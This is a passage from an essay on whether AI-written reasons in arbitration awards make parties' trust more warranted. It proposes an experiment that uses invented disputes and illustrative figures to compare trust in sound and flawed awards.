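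The evidence on whether people can spot bad reasons is thin. Henning and Langenbach's participants usually preferred specific reasons to the empty sentence, so they could tell when an explanation contained little information. Recognising that a specific, fluent explanation is false is much harder. Even the trained law students who reviewed debt files with an AI assistant found only three of six gaps in the chain of companies that had owned the debt.

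The parties have an advantage over those students because they know their own dispute, though a party that benefits from a false reason will probably keep quiet about it. Lawyers are better placed to notice a misapplied rule, if their clients can pay them to check the reasoning.

Henning and Langenbach found that reasons can raise perceived fairness, while Esch and colleagues found that explanations changed neither fairness ratings nor trust. Neither experiment included bad reasons, so neither could show whether they would lower ratings. For trust to be warranted, it matters as much that bad reasons lower it as that good reasons raise it.

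The argument is even less use to the public, who cannot read confidential awards. Most people have to rely on someone else's check, as they do when they cross a bridge without reading the engineer's calculations. This is reasonable if a competent outsider has done the check and published the result. It also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that doubts about accuracy explained more of the gap than doubts about being heard. On this view, the public needs error rates rather than reasons, which are mainly for the parties and their lawyers.

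### When good writing protects a wrong decision

Language models write fluent reasons for wrong decisions as easily as for right ones. If the fluency persuades readers, showing them the reasons will make them accept more wrong decisions as well as more right ones.

In the earlier example, 41 of 1,000 signed decisions were wrong. Suppose that 60% of losing parties accept the decision when they see only the result, that 80% accept it when they also see well-written reasons, and that the increase is the same whether the decision is right or wrong.

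| | Result only | With fluent reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 575 | 767 |
| Right decisions disputed | 384 | 192 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 25 | 33 |
| Wrong decisions disputed | 16 | 8 |

An institution could defend this trade-off because the reasons prevent 192 pointless disputes, which raise fees and lengthen delays for everyone, while leaving eight more mistakes uncorrected. But the eight losing parties suffer most of the harm. The number of justified complaints also falls by half while the number of mistakes stays the same, so managers who use complaints to measure quality will wrongly conclude that the system has improved.

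In the American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, McCormack notes research showing that parties accept outcomes more readily when they feel heard and understood. The association's team also found that restating claims accurately can improve procedural fairness. An accurate summary also makes the system less likely to overlook an argument. However, a subcontractor who sees her claim restated accurately may assume that the legal analysis is just as good, and the AI Arbitrator's process does not show her that analysis before the award. She may then accept a wrong award because the summary was right.

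None of this is a reason to withhold explanations. The subcontractor can object to the false statement about the owner's approval only because the explanation includes it. But institutions need to find out whether their explanations help people catch mistakes.

### A test an institution could run

It is hard to use live cases to compare how much parties trust right and wrong awards, because an audit of 60 awards might find only two or three that are wrong. The institution should instead run an experiment with made-up disputes whose correct outcomes it knows.

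The main difficulty is changing the quality of the reasons without changing the outcome. If the sound award gives the subcontractor $43,000 and the flawed one gives her $34,000, any difference in trust could reflect the money. The solution is to give all participants the same award, with the same outcome and equally fluent reasons, and change the evidence in the file. In an invented version of the roofing case, the award allows the owner's $6,000 deduction because she complained on 10 May, within the 14-day limit. Half of the participants receive a file in which her email is dated 10 May, which makes the award sound, and the rest receive one in which it is dated 20 May, which makes the stated reason false.

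The institution then randomly assigns each participant to play the owner or the roofer, and to see either the full award or only the result. Because each award has a sound and a flawed version, this makes eight groups. Everyone receives the complete file, as a real party would. The test should include several disputes, with errors like those the system makes, such as an omitted exhibit or a cited authority that does not support the point. The contractor should win some of the disputes, so that the results do not depend on sympathy for homeowners.

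Participants should resemble the people who will use the service, and lawyers should form a separate sample. Each person rates how likely the award is to be correct, from 0 to 100, and, separately, how fair the process was. To measure acceptance, the institution can let each loser spend $2 of the participation payment on a challenge, which returns $8 if the award is wrong. A loser who wants to earn as much as possible should challenge only if they think the chance of an error is above one in four. This is more informative than asking people whether they would accept the award, because challenging a correct award costs them money.

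The scores below are invented. They show the average answer to the question of how likely the award is to be correct.

| | Winner, sound | Winner, flawed | Loser, sound | Loser, flawed | Average | Sound minus flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 75 | 70 | 45 | 40 | 57.5 | 5 |
| Reasons shown, trust becomes more warranted | 85 | 50 | 65 | 20 | 55 | 40 |
| Reasons shown, people are merely reassured | 85 | 80 | 65 | 60 | 72.5 | 5 |

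When participants see only the result, they trust sound awards 5 points more than flawed ones, presumably because a few check the file themselves. In the second row, the reasons raise trust in sound awards and lower it in flawed ones. The difference grows to 40 points, so the reasons have helped people tell sound awards from flawed ones. In the third row, trust rises by 15 points equally for sound and flawed awards, and people are no better at telling them apart.

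An institution that looked only at average trust would choose the wrong explanation. An explanation that only reassures people raises average trust from 57.5 to 72.5, while the more useful one lowers it slightly, because half of the awards in the test are flawed and readers notice. Explanations that make people suspicious of every award would also lower the average, so a better measure is the difference in trust between sound and flawed awards.

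Results also need to be reported separately for winners and losers. Losers have a reason to look for mistakes, so showing the reasoning is still largely useful even if it helps only them find mistakes. But if losers distrust sound awards as much as flawed ones, they are probably reacting to the loss. The challenges help check this, because a loser who is merely angry may rate every award badly but hesitate to spend $2 on a challenge that is likely to fail.

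If individual answers typically vary by about 25 points, the institution would need roughly 800 participants for a good chance of detecting that reasons widen the difference between sound and flawed awards by 10 points. It would need about four times as many to detect a 10-point difference in that effect between winners and losers. The institution can start with the smaller test, because an effect as large as the one in the table would show up clearly.

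The experiment's results may be too optimistic, because participants who expect a test probably read more carefully than a busy builder would. The experiment also cannot detect influences that the reasons leave out. Only rerunning the system on altered files can reveal those.

The institution can run a simpler version with the public. It tells some people that an outside auditor found errors in 2% of awards and tells others 20%, then asks both groups how much they would trust an award. If both groups report the same level of trust, publishing the figure has not made their trust more warranted. The institution might then try "20 wrong awards in 1,000" instead of a percentage, or compare the figure with the error rate of human arbitrators.
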